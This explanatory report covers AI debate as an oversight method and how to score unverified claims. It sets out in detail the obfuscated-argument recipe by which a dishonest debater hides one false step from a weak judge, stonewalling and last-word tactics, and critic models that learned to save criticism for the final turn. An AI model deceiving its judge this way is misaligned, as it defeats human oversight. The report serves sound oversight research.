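# Scoring penalties for unverified and unverifiable claims in AI debate

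## Debate, obfuscated arguments and the case for penalties

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check directly. Two AI debaters argue over a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, whose verdict determines their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a human to judge unaided. On such tasks, training on human approval rewards whatever looks right. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The layperson will then get lazy and wrong answers. Paying a rival physicist to expose the mistakes might change that.

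Both debaters see the question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Copies of a single model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. The scheme rests on the claim by Irving and his co-authors that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

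A judge who knows less than either debater might still catch a false claim, because the debaters can break it into subclaims, smaller claims offered in its support, and then argue about only one of them. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2^20, a little over a million, and Alice gives a count that is too high. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, she must also state the count for the lower half of the range. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, who knows the true counts, says which. Alice then divides that half, Bob again picks out the part with a wrong count, and after twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge does some arithmetic and one test, leaving about a million other numbers unexamined, but Bob would have steered the debate towards any of them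 if the error had been there.

Irving and his co-authors turned this reasoning into a theorem. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof places no limit on the debaters' computing power, an assumption that becomes important below. They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two programs took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance.

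### Claims that nobody checks

Another of their examples shows how this kind of game treats an unchecked claim. Two people can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot, and each person may reveal one pixel. Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, the judge may as well believe her. The default verdict, meaning what the judge assumes about an unchecked claim, is therefore that the claim is true. This default is sensible as long as the opponent can find the lie.

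From here on, this report distinguishes three similar terms. A claim is *unsupported* if the debater has offered no evidence for it. It is *unverified* if the judge has not checked it in this debate. It is *unverifiable* if this judge could not check it within the time and ability available, whether or not it is true. For example, it is true that there are 41,538 primes below 500,000, and a debater could support the claim with the output of a counting program. The claim is unverifiable for a judge with ten minutes and a pencil. A judge with a computer could check it in a moment, so for her it is only unverified until she does. Most claims in a debate stay unverified by design, because the judge checks only the final claim the debate reaches.

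A debate protocol (the game's rules and rewards) should be *complete*, meaning that an honest debater can win with a true answer, and *sound*, meaning that an honest debater can defeat a false answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) adds to soundness the requirement that the honest debater need only computation comparable to its dishonest opponent's. Without this requirement, which came out of experience with people, a liar could win by setting problems too hard for anyone to solve.

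### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano had humans play the game, with debaters who understood physics well and judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical one asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

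Free-form debates worked poorly. The dishonest debater dodged questions, changed the subject, or used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to pick one claim to pursue, and they could question a copy of their opponent who had not seen the later argument. In a later version, they also gave up a little of their score to choose where the debate went next. These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity but did not help an honest debater who had no idea where the mistake was.

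Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, friction aside, both jets must travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, seemed to give one pipe more pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but could not find the flawed step. The team did not want to rely on the perpetual motion argument winning because it was simpler, since the method is meant to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments against each other.

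The prime-counting game fails in the same way when the debaters have limits. Suppose they can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate in long ones. Alice overstates the total by 16 and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Both halves look slightly high by Bob's estimate, so he has to pick one blindly, and about half the excess is in the half he doesn't pick. After four rounds, about one miscounted prime remains in the range under discussion, and after several more there is probably none, so Alice's figure is likely to be correct by the time they reach a range Bob can count.

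In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem extended beyond the question about pipes. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. They laid out several of these arguments as trees of yes-or-no subquestions and saw no easy way to find the mistake without examining every node. At the early forks, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the mistake.

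In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer to be defended and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to help the debater reach the conclusion if it is false and the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then treats each of those two claims as a new answer to defend and repeats the process. The 50% figure matters most, because it gives the opponent no reason to attack one claim rather than the other. The opponent would attack the subclaim if it were almost certainly false, and the step from the subclaim to the answer if the subclaim were almost certainly true.

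### One false leaf in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can follow the mistake by hand. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. Recall that "A ⇒ F" (if A then F) is false only when A is true and F is false. The debater picks some proposition A that both sides think 50% likely and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together, (1) and (2) imply F, which is false, so they cannot both be true. Exactly one is wrong, (2) if A is true and (1) if A is false, so the opponent would have to know whether A is true to say which.

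Now the debater defends each in turn, with two fresh propositions B and C that are also 50% likely and unrelated to A. In support of (1):

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

And in support of (2):

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Both pairs are valid arguments, since in each the two lines together imply the claim being defended. The tree has four leaves, the claims at the bottom, and there are four cases to check.

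If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) both hold because their consequents are true. But A ⇒ F is false, so (2.1) holds only if C is false, and (2.2) only if C is true. If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) both hold. But (1.1) then holds only if B is false, and (1.2) only if B is true.

| A | Proposition that decides | The only false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | (2.1) | 1/4 |
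| true | C is false | (2.2) | 1/4 |
| false | B is true | (1.1) | 1/4 |
| false | B is false | (1.2) | 1/4 |

The same pattern continues to any depth. Splitting a true claim this way yields two true claims, and splitting a false claim yields one true and one false, so each level doubles the number of leaves but only one leaf is false. Ten levels give 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true. The dishonest debater does not have to write them all down, because a debate follows a single path from top to bottom. She needs only ten splits, each of which requires one new proposition of uncertain truth.

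Her opponent knows for good independent reasons that F is false, but all he can honestly say about a given leaf is that it has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. He can't be more definite, because she chose the propositions precisely because neither of them knows whether they are true. If he guesses at each fork, he reaches the false leaf once in 1,024 debates. A judge who checks 50 leaves at random finds it about 5% of the time, and must check 512 for an even chance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, shows more generally that when one answer in a transcript is wrong and neither side knows which, the honest debater may have to check every step, which removes the saving in work that made debate attractive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise puts the opponent's chances at no better than random guessing.

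Under the older rules, a debater who fails to identify a flaw loses. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can then use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. If most debates end in draws, training doesn't reward debaters for being right.

### The honest argument that looks the same

Obfuscated arguments would not be very troubling if they looked odd, because the judge could then learn to distrust them. Some do, as in Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration, which concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, citing a test for compositeness and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there is none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater cannot say which half is wrong without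 coming close to factoring the number. Her opponent can reply that he is also sure her proof contains a mistake but cannot say where. She may still be able to persuade the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, and Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular case to defeat debate.

The physics arguments give the judge no such help. One honest tree drawn up by Barnes and Christiano had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, and the two sides' confidence in a leaf differed by at most 100% against 96%. To find for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask. An honest argument of this kind is also conjunctive, meaning that an error in any one of many places could make it fail. As with the obfuscated tree for F, the judge sees a large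 argument, one debater who thinks it is safe to trust, and another who thinks it contains an error somewhere. Every leaf she checks is correct in the honest argument, and almost every leaf is correct in the obfuscated one. A judge who misreads just one leaf in a hundred would "find" about ten errors in a flawless argument of 1,024 leaves, while the dishonest argument contains only one.

If the judge instead asked whether the argument reflects how the debater really came to believe the conclusion, an honest debater would often fail that test as well. Experts use shortcuts and trained instincts, so to convince a layperson they have to construct a longer argument that they never used themselves. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more claims in which experts can justifiably be 90% confident than claims for which they could write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can verify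 at every step. An AI debater may be in a worse position, because much of what it relies on may be reasoning, calculation or learned intuition that the judge cannot inspect. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that worked throughout training. A debater could in principle defend the rule by reporting how well it worked on each part of the training data, but no efficient system would have kept those records.

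The result has been influential, but the experimental evidence for it is limited. In the same interview, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. The team had made a number of them and judged that a practised debater could do it in general, but had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the flaws. The logic of the four leaves is sound, but nobody would mistake nested conditionals for ordinary physics, and the claim that natural-language versions pass as honest rests on the judgement of a small group. That judgement is plausible, since mathematicians have believed faulty proofs for years, and later theoretical work has taken the problem as its starting point.

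### Making unchecked claims costly

The dishonest debater in the 1,024-leaf example benefits from a default verdict that counts unchecked claims as true, which leaves her opponent to do all the work of finding the bad one. An obvious correction is to shift some of that work to her. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post soon suggested a way to do this. Each debater would write out a full argument in terms the judge understands. The opponent could then quote any passage and call it unsupported, and the debater who wrote it would have to point to the sentences that support it. The person who replied in the thread liked the idea but cautioned that it works only for arguments short enough to write out.

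Other versions allow long arguments but change how unverified claims are scored. The judge can treat every unverified claim as false, or count a claim only if it comes with evidence she can look up. The rules can also impose a *charge*, points a debater loses for an unsupported or unverified claim whether or not it is true, or require a *stake*, points a debater loses only if somebody refutes the claim. These options are attractive because they require little of the judge. She may be unable to tell good physics from bad, but she can count the claims she has not checked, and obfuscation requires a great many of them.

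Unfortunately, a good deal of honest argument also depends on claims the judge cannot check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contains a case in which the true answer depends on K separate features of the world all being present. The honest debater has to reveal all K, while the debater arguing for the false answer only has to avoid revealing any. If the judge has time to check only a few, penalties for the rest fall entirely on the honest debater. These would be false penalties, meaning penalties on true claims, and enough of them would teach a debater to leave out true claims that are hard to show. This would improve soundness but reduce completeness. Some later designs openly accept a version of this tradeoff. For example, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rejects certain delicate arguments, including true ones, because it cannot distinguish them from false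 ones.

A penalty must therefore penalize obfuscation more than honest reliance on hard subclaims. If a debater loses one point for each unchecked leaf and the judge checks none of the 1,024 leaves, the argument for F loses 1,024 points, but so does a true argument of the same size, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them.

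## Counting an unchecked claim as false

A judge can penalize unchecked claims by changing what she assumes about them, without deducting points. In the AI Alignment Forum post *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) considers a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Two debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. Alice says the total is 92. Bob says it is 91, because the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but she cannot add up either half.

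The judge might treat Bob's figure of 50 in one of three ways. She might accept it because Alice has not disproved it, as the judge does in the prime-counting game. This default is *true unless refuted*. She might instead reject it until Bob breaks it down into additions she can do herself, which makes the default *false unless shown*. Or she might estimate how likely the figure is to be correct, say 60%, and let that uncertainty count in her verdict, which makes the default *belief-based*.

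Counting unchecked claims as true unless refuted lets the 1,024-leaf argument for F win almost every time, while counting them as false unless shown to be true defeats both that argument and any honest argument of the same size. A judge who goes by her beliefs might give each leaf a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true, or about 99.9%. If she assumes that errors are independent, she gives the whole argument a (1,023/1,024)^1,024 chance of being true, or about 37%. She would give an honest argument the same chance if its leaves looked equally safe to her.

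If a judge counts every unchecked claim as false, even debates that otherwise work will fail. In the prime-counting game, the judge tests a single number and leaves the twenty undisputed counts unverified. If she counts those as false, she can never accept the correct total. The rule is usable only for a narrower set of claims, such as those the opponent disputes or those for which an honest debater could easily produce evidence.

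Counting a claim as false means counting its denial as true, even though the denial is often unproven too. Suppose the question is whether the list adds up to more than 91. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and neither offers support. If the judge counts Alice's claim as false, Bob wins, though his answer is equally unsupported. If the question were instead whether the list adds up to 91 or less, Bob would be the one making the claim, and Alice would win by the same default. The rules therefore have to specify who carries the burden of proof.

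### The trouble with an honest judge

abramdemski argues that the belief-based default would train debaters badly, both while they are poor at the game and once they are good at it. It seems the most natural default, though, since the judge only has to say what she thinks.

Early in training, both debaters make many false claims. If Bob catches Alice in one, the judge learns little about who has the right answer, because Bob's own case may be just as bad. An honest judge may still think Alice's answer is more likely to be right, in which case Alice gets the reward despite the lie. Debaters are supposed to be rewarded for breaking a sum into halves because an opponent would expose any false half, but an untrained opponent can't do this reliably. The judge therefore has no reason to believe the breakdown, so the debaters have no reason to learn to give one.

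Late in training, the difficulty depends on how much the judge trusts the debaters. If she distrusts them, she has only their claims about parts of the list and a few additions she can do herself, which aren't enough to settle the total. If she trusts them, she knows that the debater who answers first will normally take the correct answer and leave the other to defend a wrong one, so she discounts whatever the second debater says, including his criticisms. In a mock debate in abramdemski's post, the first debater gives a total and refuses to support it. Her opponent supplies a breakdown and complains. The first debater replies that the judge trusts her more and that the evidence could never be sufficient anyway, and she wins.

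Scaling the reward with the judge's confidence makes the early problem less severe. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a design in which a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its debater a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one. A debater whose lie lowers the judge's confidence in her answer from 75% to 65% then gets a smaller reward, even if she still wins. However, a lie about a side issue shouldn't change an honest judge's confidence in the answer, so it wouldn't reduce the liar's reward. The design relies on debaters backing up their factual claims, for instance with links to papers or with code that the judge can run.

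abramdemski considers borrowing a rule from school debate instead. Any statement that nobody opposes would count as right, and any refuted statement as wrong, unless somebody refutes the refutation, and so on. The post quickly dismisses this as a reward for getting in the last word. Another possibility is that the first debater to say something the judge can recognize as false loses, with the judge falling back on her honest opinion if neither does. This looked good to abramdemski at first, but it gives no credit for claims that survive without refutation. A debater who breaks down a sum gains nothing from it and gives the opponent more to attack, so the safest course is to say very little.

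Christiano answered with a rule that depends on how much time remains. If no time remains, the judge makes her best guess. If there is time for N more steps and nobody has challenged a statement, she assumes that its author could have defended it in an N-step debate. A debater who justifies her claims also beats one who neither justifies his own nor challenges hers, which deals with the stonewalling in the mock debate. Christiano conceded that the assumption would be wrong early in training. Even later, he wrote, the lack of a challenge would show only that neither debater expects to gain much by making one. That can be true of an obfuscated argument, which he and Barnes described five months later, even though the argument contains a false step.

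Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, defended the honest judge. She suggested training the system on human debates first, so it doesn't have to learn from wins and losses alone. She also suggested assigning the debaters to "yes" and "no" instead of letting one choose an answer first, so the judge can't infer who is right from who spoke first. abramdemski agreed that this would greatly reduce the concern. The late half of the argument therefore applies mainly to debates where debaters choose their answers freely. The early half still holds, because a judge who only reports beliefs about the answer has no reason to punish a false claim that doesn't bear on it.

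### Dropped arguments in competitive debate

Competitive debaters have decades of experience with a rule that counts claims as true unless refuted. In American high school and college debate, Bryan Garner explains in the ABA Journal, judges treat a "dropped" argument, one the other side doesn't answer, as conceded. This saves the judge from weighing the argument herself, but it also rewards debaters for making more points than their opponents have time to answer. Garner describes debaters making points rapidly for this purpose, a practice known as spreading.

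*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former competitor, has enough detail to show how severe this can be. In policy debate, a format with two teams of two, many speakers read at about 300 words a minute. In the high school version, the affirmative team's first rebuttal lasts five minutes and follows two opposing speeches of eight and five minutes. At that speed, the speaker has 1,500 words to answer 3,900. Obfuscation works differently, because the opponent could answer any one leaf claim if he knew which was false. Under both tactics, though, the default counts every unanswered claim in favour of the debater who made it.

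According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in Public Forum debate generally treat an unanswered argument as agreed, but the debater must still explain why the concession matters. In World Schools and British Parliamentary debate, judges don't always treat an unanswered argument as agreed. A stricter judge can require an argument to be adequate on its face before she treats silence as agreement. Jacobs, in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, lists six obligations of reasonable argument, one of which is to make a prima facie case, meaning a case good enough to stand if nobody answers it.

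Policy debate combines two of the defaults. The affirmative team must prove its proposition, so the proposition counts as false unless proven, while individual arguments on either side count as true unless answered. This division suits a contest that must produce a winner within ninety minutes. It also avoids the problem of two unsupported answers, because under the rules the affirmative team loses if neither team proves anything. An AI debate about two rival totals has no natural affirmative side to carry that burden.

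Having the last word causes a similar problem with AI debaters. According to the 2026 post, critic models in a recent research project learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could reply. If unanswered claims count as true, these criticisms do too, even when they are wrong. Policy debate limits this problem by forbidding new arguments in the last four speeches and by letting the affirmative team speak last. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, a former debater who works on AI debate, suggested accepting an argument only if it appears in a debater's first speech or responds directly to something new.

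Elasky did not otherwise expect much from copying human formats. Human debaters lay out their whole case in the opening speeches, but theorists are interested in AI debate largely because its argument trees can be too big to write out. He pointed out that requiring the whole argument in writing would limit debate to problems in the complexity class MA, roughly those where a quick checker using some randomness can verify a short written proof. MA lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller. A judge who counts everything outside the written text as false imposes the same limit. David Africa, another former competitor, thought human debate was more useful as a source of warnings, because debaters learn to speak fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" when judges reward it.

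### Why silence can be evidence

The best case for treating a claim as false unless it is shown to be true comes from the economics of disclosure, which studies what a listener should conclude when an informed speaker could have produced evidence but didn't. A game from an experiment that Frechette (2017) presented illustrates the idea. An urn holds two blue balls and one red. A receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and a sender wins $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Suppose the sender has seen the ball. If he can say anything, he will always say "red", so the receiver should ignore him, guess blue and be right two times in three. If the rules allow him only to tell the truth or stay silent, he will speak whenever the ball is red, so the receiver can take silence to mean blue and always guess correctly.

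The same reasoning works when evidence comes in degrees. Imagine six debaters whose evidence makes their claims 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% likely. The judge knows these figures but not which debater she is facing. Each debater can show his evidence without penalty but cannot alter it. If the judge gave a silent debater the average, 50%, the three strongest would show their evidence to get more. The remaining three average only 20%, so the debater with 40% would show his too. That leaves an average of 10%, so the debater with 20% would do the same. Only the 0% debater has nothing to gain by showing his evidence, so the judge is right to read silence as 0%.

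Grossman and Milgrom, in separate work in 1981, showed why a sceptical listener can force out all the evidence when everyone with a good case can prove it. Economists call this unraveling, and Frechette lists it as the case in which the sender transmits all his information. The judge doesn't have to understand the subject or catch anyone lying. If honest debaters could always support their true claims, counting claims as false unless shown to be true wouldn't penalize them.

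The physics debates did not meet this condition, since Barnes had good reasons for her answer about the water jets but could not refute the opposing argument. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed why unraveling stops when some honest speakers have no proof. Suppose the group doubles to twelve debaters, two at each of the six levels, and only one of each pair has evidence he can show. The six without evidence have to stay silent, however strong their claims are. The debaters who can show only 0% or 20% now prefer to stay silent too, so that they pass for debaters without evidence. The eight silent claims have an average chance of 40%. Everyone who can show more than that does so, and the debater who can show exactly 40% doesn't care either way.

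If the judge treats silence as worthless in this second group, everyone with positive evidence will reveal it, but she will treat the silent debater whose claim is certainly true as if it were certainly false. If she gives silence its correct average of 40%, the debater with worthless evidence gets too much credit because he is averaged with the other silent debaters. She cannot avoid both mistakes with a single default.

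### How often an unproved claim is true

The effect on individual claims is easy to calculate. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that a true claim comes with proof with probability q, and that a false one never does. A debater always shows proof if he has it. Unproved true claims then make up (1−q)/2 of all claims and false ones 1/2, so the probability that an unproved claim is true is

(1−q)/2 ÷ [(1−q)/2 + 1/2] = (1−q)/(2−q).

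For 1,000 claims, the numbers are as follows.

| q | True and proved | True but unproved | False and unproved | Chance that an unproved claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

At q = 0.9, the judge who counts unproved claims as false makes 50 mistakes in 1,000. At q = 0.2 she makes 400, and she rejects four out of every five true claims. All these mistakes are false penalties, because no false claim in this example has proof. Yet if she must answer yes or no about an unproved claim, "false" remains her best guess even at q = 0.2, since only 44% of unproved claims are true. That is a weak reason to make "false" the default when the default decides what a debater learns to say.

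A belief-based judge would instead report 44%, which is more accurate. But if the debater's reward follows the judge's confidence, an invented claim earns the same 44% as a true claim without proof. At q = 0.9 it would earn only 9%. The belief-based default therefore rewards bluffing most in subjects where honest debaters can prove least. Counting unproved claims as false removes the reward for bluffing, but it also removes the reward for the 400 true claims that lack proof.

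The figures also assume that half of all claims are true. If the share is p, an unproved claim has a p(1−q)/(1−pq) chance of being true. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this is 76%, so "false" is no longer the best guess. In the argument for F, 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves are true. Even if each true leaf had a 90% chance of coming with proof, a leaf without proof would still be 99% likely to be true. A judge who called it false would almost certainly be wrong about the leaf, though she would be right to reject the argument. To reject it honestly, she must withhold belief from the conclusion rather than claim to have found a false leaf.

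Proof may also be unreliable. Suppose half of all claims are true and q is still 0.9, but false claims come with something that looks like proof 30% of the time. Then only 75% of the claims that appear proved are true, and 12.5% of the rest are true as well. The problem is much worse with an obfuscated argument, because a judge who only checks whether the debater has offered support will find it for every claim above the leaves. So q is useful only if it refers to proof that the judge can check down to the leaves.

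### The best rule for a judge who can check one thing

So far, each claim has come with either complete proof or none. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what a listener should do when she can check only part of a speaker's case. The speaker wants her to accept a request, whether or not he deserves it. He knows the two facts that determine whether she should accept, but she can check only one of them. She wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and she can punish a lie only by refusing the request.

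In one example, each of two facts is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if the numbers add up to at least 1. The listener can check only one number. If she ignores the speaker, her best rule is to accept when the number she checks is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which number to show and accepts only when it is at least 2/3, her error rate falls to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. Under this rule, one ninth of the justified requests fail because neither number is high enough, and two ninths of the unjustified ones succeed.

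Another of their examples shows why she cannot avoid this. An employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his last two jobs, but she has time to call only one former employer. A worker who did well in just one job can claim to have done well in both. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision about each type of worker under three rules.

| Employer's rule | Did well in both jobs | Only in the first | Only in the second | Sum |
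|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always check the first job | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check one job at random | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the sum is at least 1 for every rule. If the employer hires someone after a good report on one job, she would also hire a worker who did well only in that job and made the same claims. She cannot judge all three workers correctly, though she can choose which to misjudge. In debate terms, hiring nobody is perfectly sound but has zero completeness. Random checks never turn away a good worker but let through half of the others.

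Hiring nobody corresponds to treating a claim as false unless shown, since one phone call cannot confirm good work at both jobs. The random check corresponds to treating it as true unless refuted. If a share d of requests is justified, rejecting all of them is wrong with probability d. Checking one fact at random is wrong with probability at most (1−d)/2, because an unjustified speaker has to lie about at least one of the two facts, and the listener has at least an even chance of checking a false one. d and (1−d)/2 are equal at d = 1/3, so a listener who chooses the better rule errs at most a third of the time. If a tenth of requests are justified, rejecting everything is wrong 10% of the time and the random check up to 45%, while if half are justified, the figures are 50% and at most 25%.

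Checking helps a judge much less when she faces 1,024 leaves, because 50 random checks miss a single false leaf 95% of the time. She makes fewer mistakes by rejecting every argument if less than about 49% of them are honest, and by accepting every argument that survives her checks if more are. Her default verdict is therefore mostly a guess about how many honest arguments she will see. Training makes this harder to guess, since debaters will produce more of whatever wins.

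In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the speaker has an optimal strategy against an optimal rule that gives the listener no reason to depart from the rule, even after she has heard him and updated her beliefs. This matters for an honest judge because the listener doesn't have to bind herself to verdicts she disbelieves. The result doesn't answer abramdemski's worry about early training, because it concerns a speaker who already plays optimally. The model also has only one speaker, whereas in a debate an opponent might tell the listener where to look.

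A judge can be too sceptical about the facts a debater hasn't shown, even when the debater had a free choice of what to show. The judge may assume that the debater has shown his best fact, so everything he kept back must be worse. *Selected Facts*, a later paper on a related problem, finds that this inference can fail. In its model, a sender always wants a receiver to accept a proposal, and the receiver wants to accept only if the average value of several facts is high enough. In the sender's best outcome, she does not always reveal her strongest fact, so the receiver has to allow that she may be understating her case.

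### Which true claims the judge loses

Counting unproved claims as false works well when true claims nearly always come with proof that the judge can check. This depends on the judge as well as the claim. For a count of primes, the probability q that a true claim comes with proof the judge can check is close to 1 if she has a computer and close to 0 if she has only a pencil. The right way to score a missing proof therefore differs between the two judges, even when the debaters make the same claims.

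Even if q is high for single claims, the judge may reject most long honest arguments. Suppose an honest argument needs n subclaims, all true, and each independently has a 90% chance of coming with proof. If the judge rejects the argument whenever any subclaim lacks proof, she accepts it with probability 0.9^n. This is 35% for ten subclaims and 4% for thirty, which is about the size of the partly expanded physics tree that Barnes and Christiano drew up. She also rejects every obfuscated argument, provided that no false claim ever appears proved.

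When a judge counts unchecked claims as false, the true claims she rejects are those that rest on more steps than she can follow, on an expert's trained instinct, or on an AI debater's hidden computation. She also needs debate most for these claims, since she could have checked many of the easy ones herself. A debater who learns to omit them will give better-supported answers to questions about what a report contains, where he can usually quote the relevant line. But if he is asked which of two water jets travels farther, he may have no proof of the correct answer, and the judge will treat his silence the same way she treats a liar's.

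## Requiring evidence the judge can look up

Counting unproved claims as false works best when honest debaters can nearly always produce proof. Experimenters can arrange this by asking questions about a text, because most true claims about a text are supported by a line in it. The best-known debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 used such questions and had debaters support their claims with quotations the judge could trust to be accurate.

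### Quotations the judge can trust

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and were ones that most people get wrong when they have only 45 seconds with the story. In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one.

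In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The debate platform highlighted quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were verbatim, and listed them in the order they appear in the story. For everything else, she had only the debater's word, though she could ask for support. Nobody told her to count unquoted claims as false. Irving and colleagues had proposed that a debater caught lying should lose automatically, but Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. The judge only had to estimate how likely each answer was to be the one marked correct. Judges still usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie.

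The only explicit penalty for length fell on the judge. Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% loses 0.15 points before the deduction for rounds, and one who answers 50–50 loses 1. Without the deduction, she could keep asking for quotations until she had the whole story and no longer needed the debaters. Two debaters can reveal 500 characters a round, so this would take about 55 rounds and cost her about 2.7 points, far more than giving up at the start. The debaters' scores had no such deduction, because a debater who expected to lose might then argue badly to finish sooner. The rule therefore limited how much the judge could check without making any particular claim costly to the debater who made it.

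Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest available. Their debates were also about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and lasted three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. Each debater had to put tags around any words it quoted from the story. A program then searched the story for each tagged quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it did not. The program did not check untagged quotations.

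The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations, and the debaters were instructed to point out, where relevant, that an opponent had offered no direct quotations. This makes an unsupported claim risky, but the judge still decides how much the missing quotation matters. Neither experiment deducted a fixed number of points for an unsupported claim.

The *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* from the AI company Anthropic describes an earlier version of this system, which marked a quotation as unverified even if the debater had only made a harmless copying error. This is a small false penalty, since the judge would ignore real support for a true claim. Honest debaters can mostly avoid it by copying carefully. When Khan and colleagues examined their human judges' mistakes, they found that an honest expert's unverified quotations had not contributed to any of the wrong verdicts in debates.

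### What the experiments found

Both teams compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions with human judges between February and August 2023. People played the experts in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 in 87 debates and 76 consultancies. In the main human test by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

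| Experts | Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in the 2023 experiment. It gave the judge less than half as much new quoted text per round as human debaters did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. A few months later, GPT-4-Turbo did better, partly because the researchers generated sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations.

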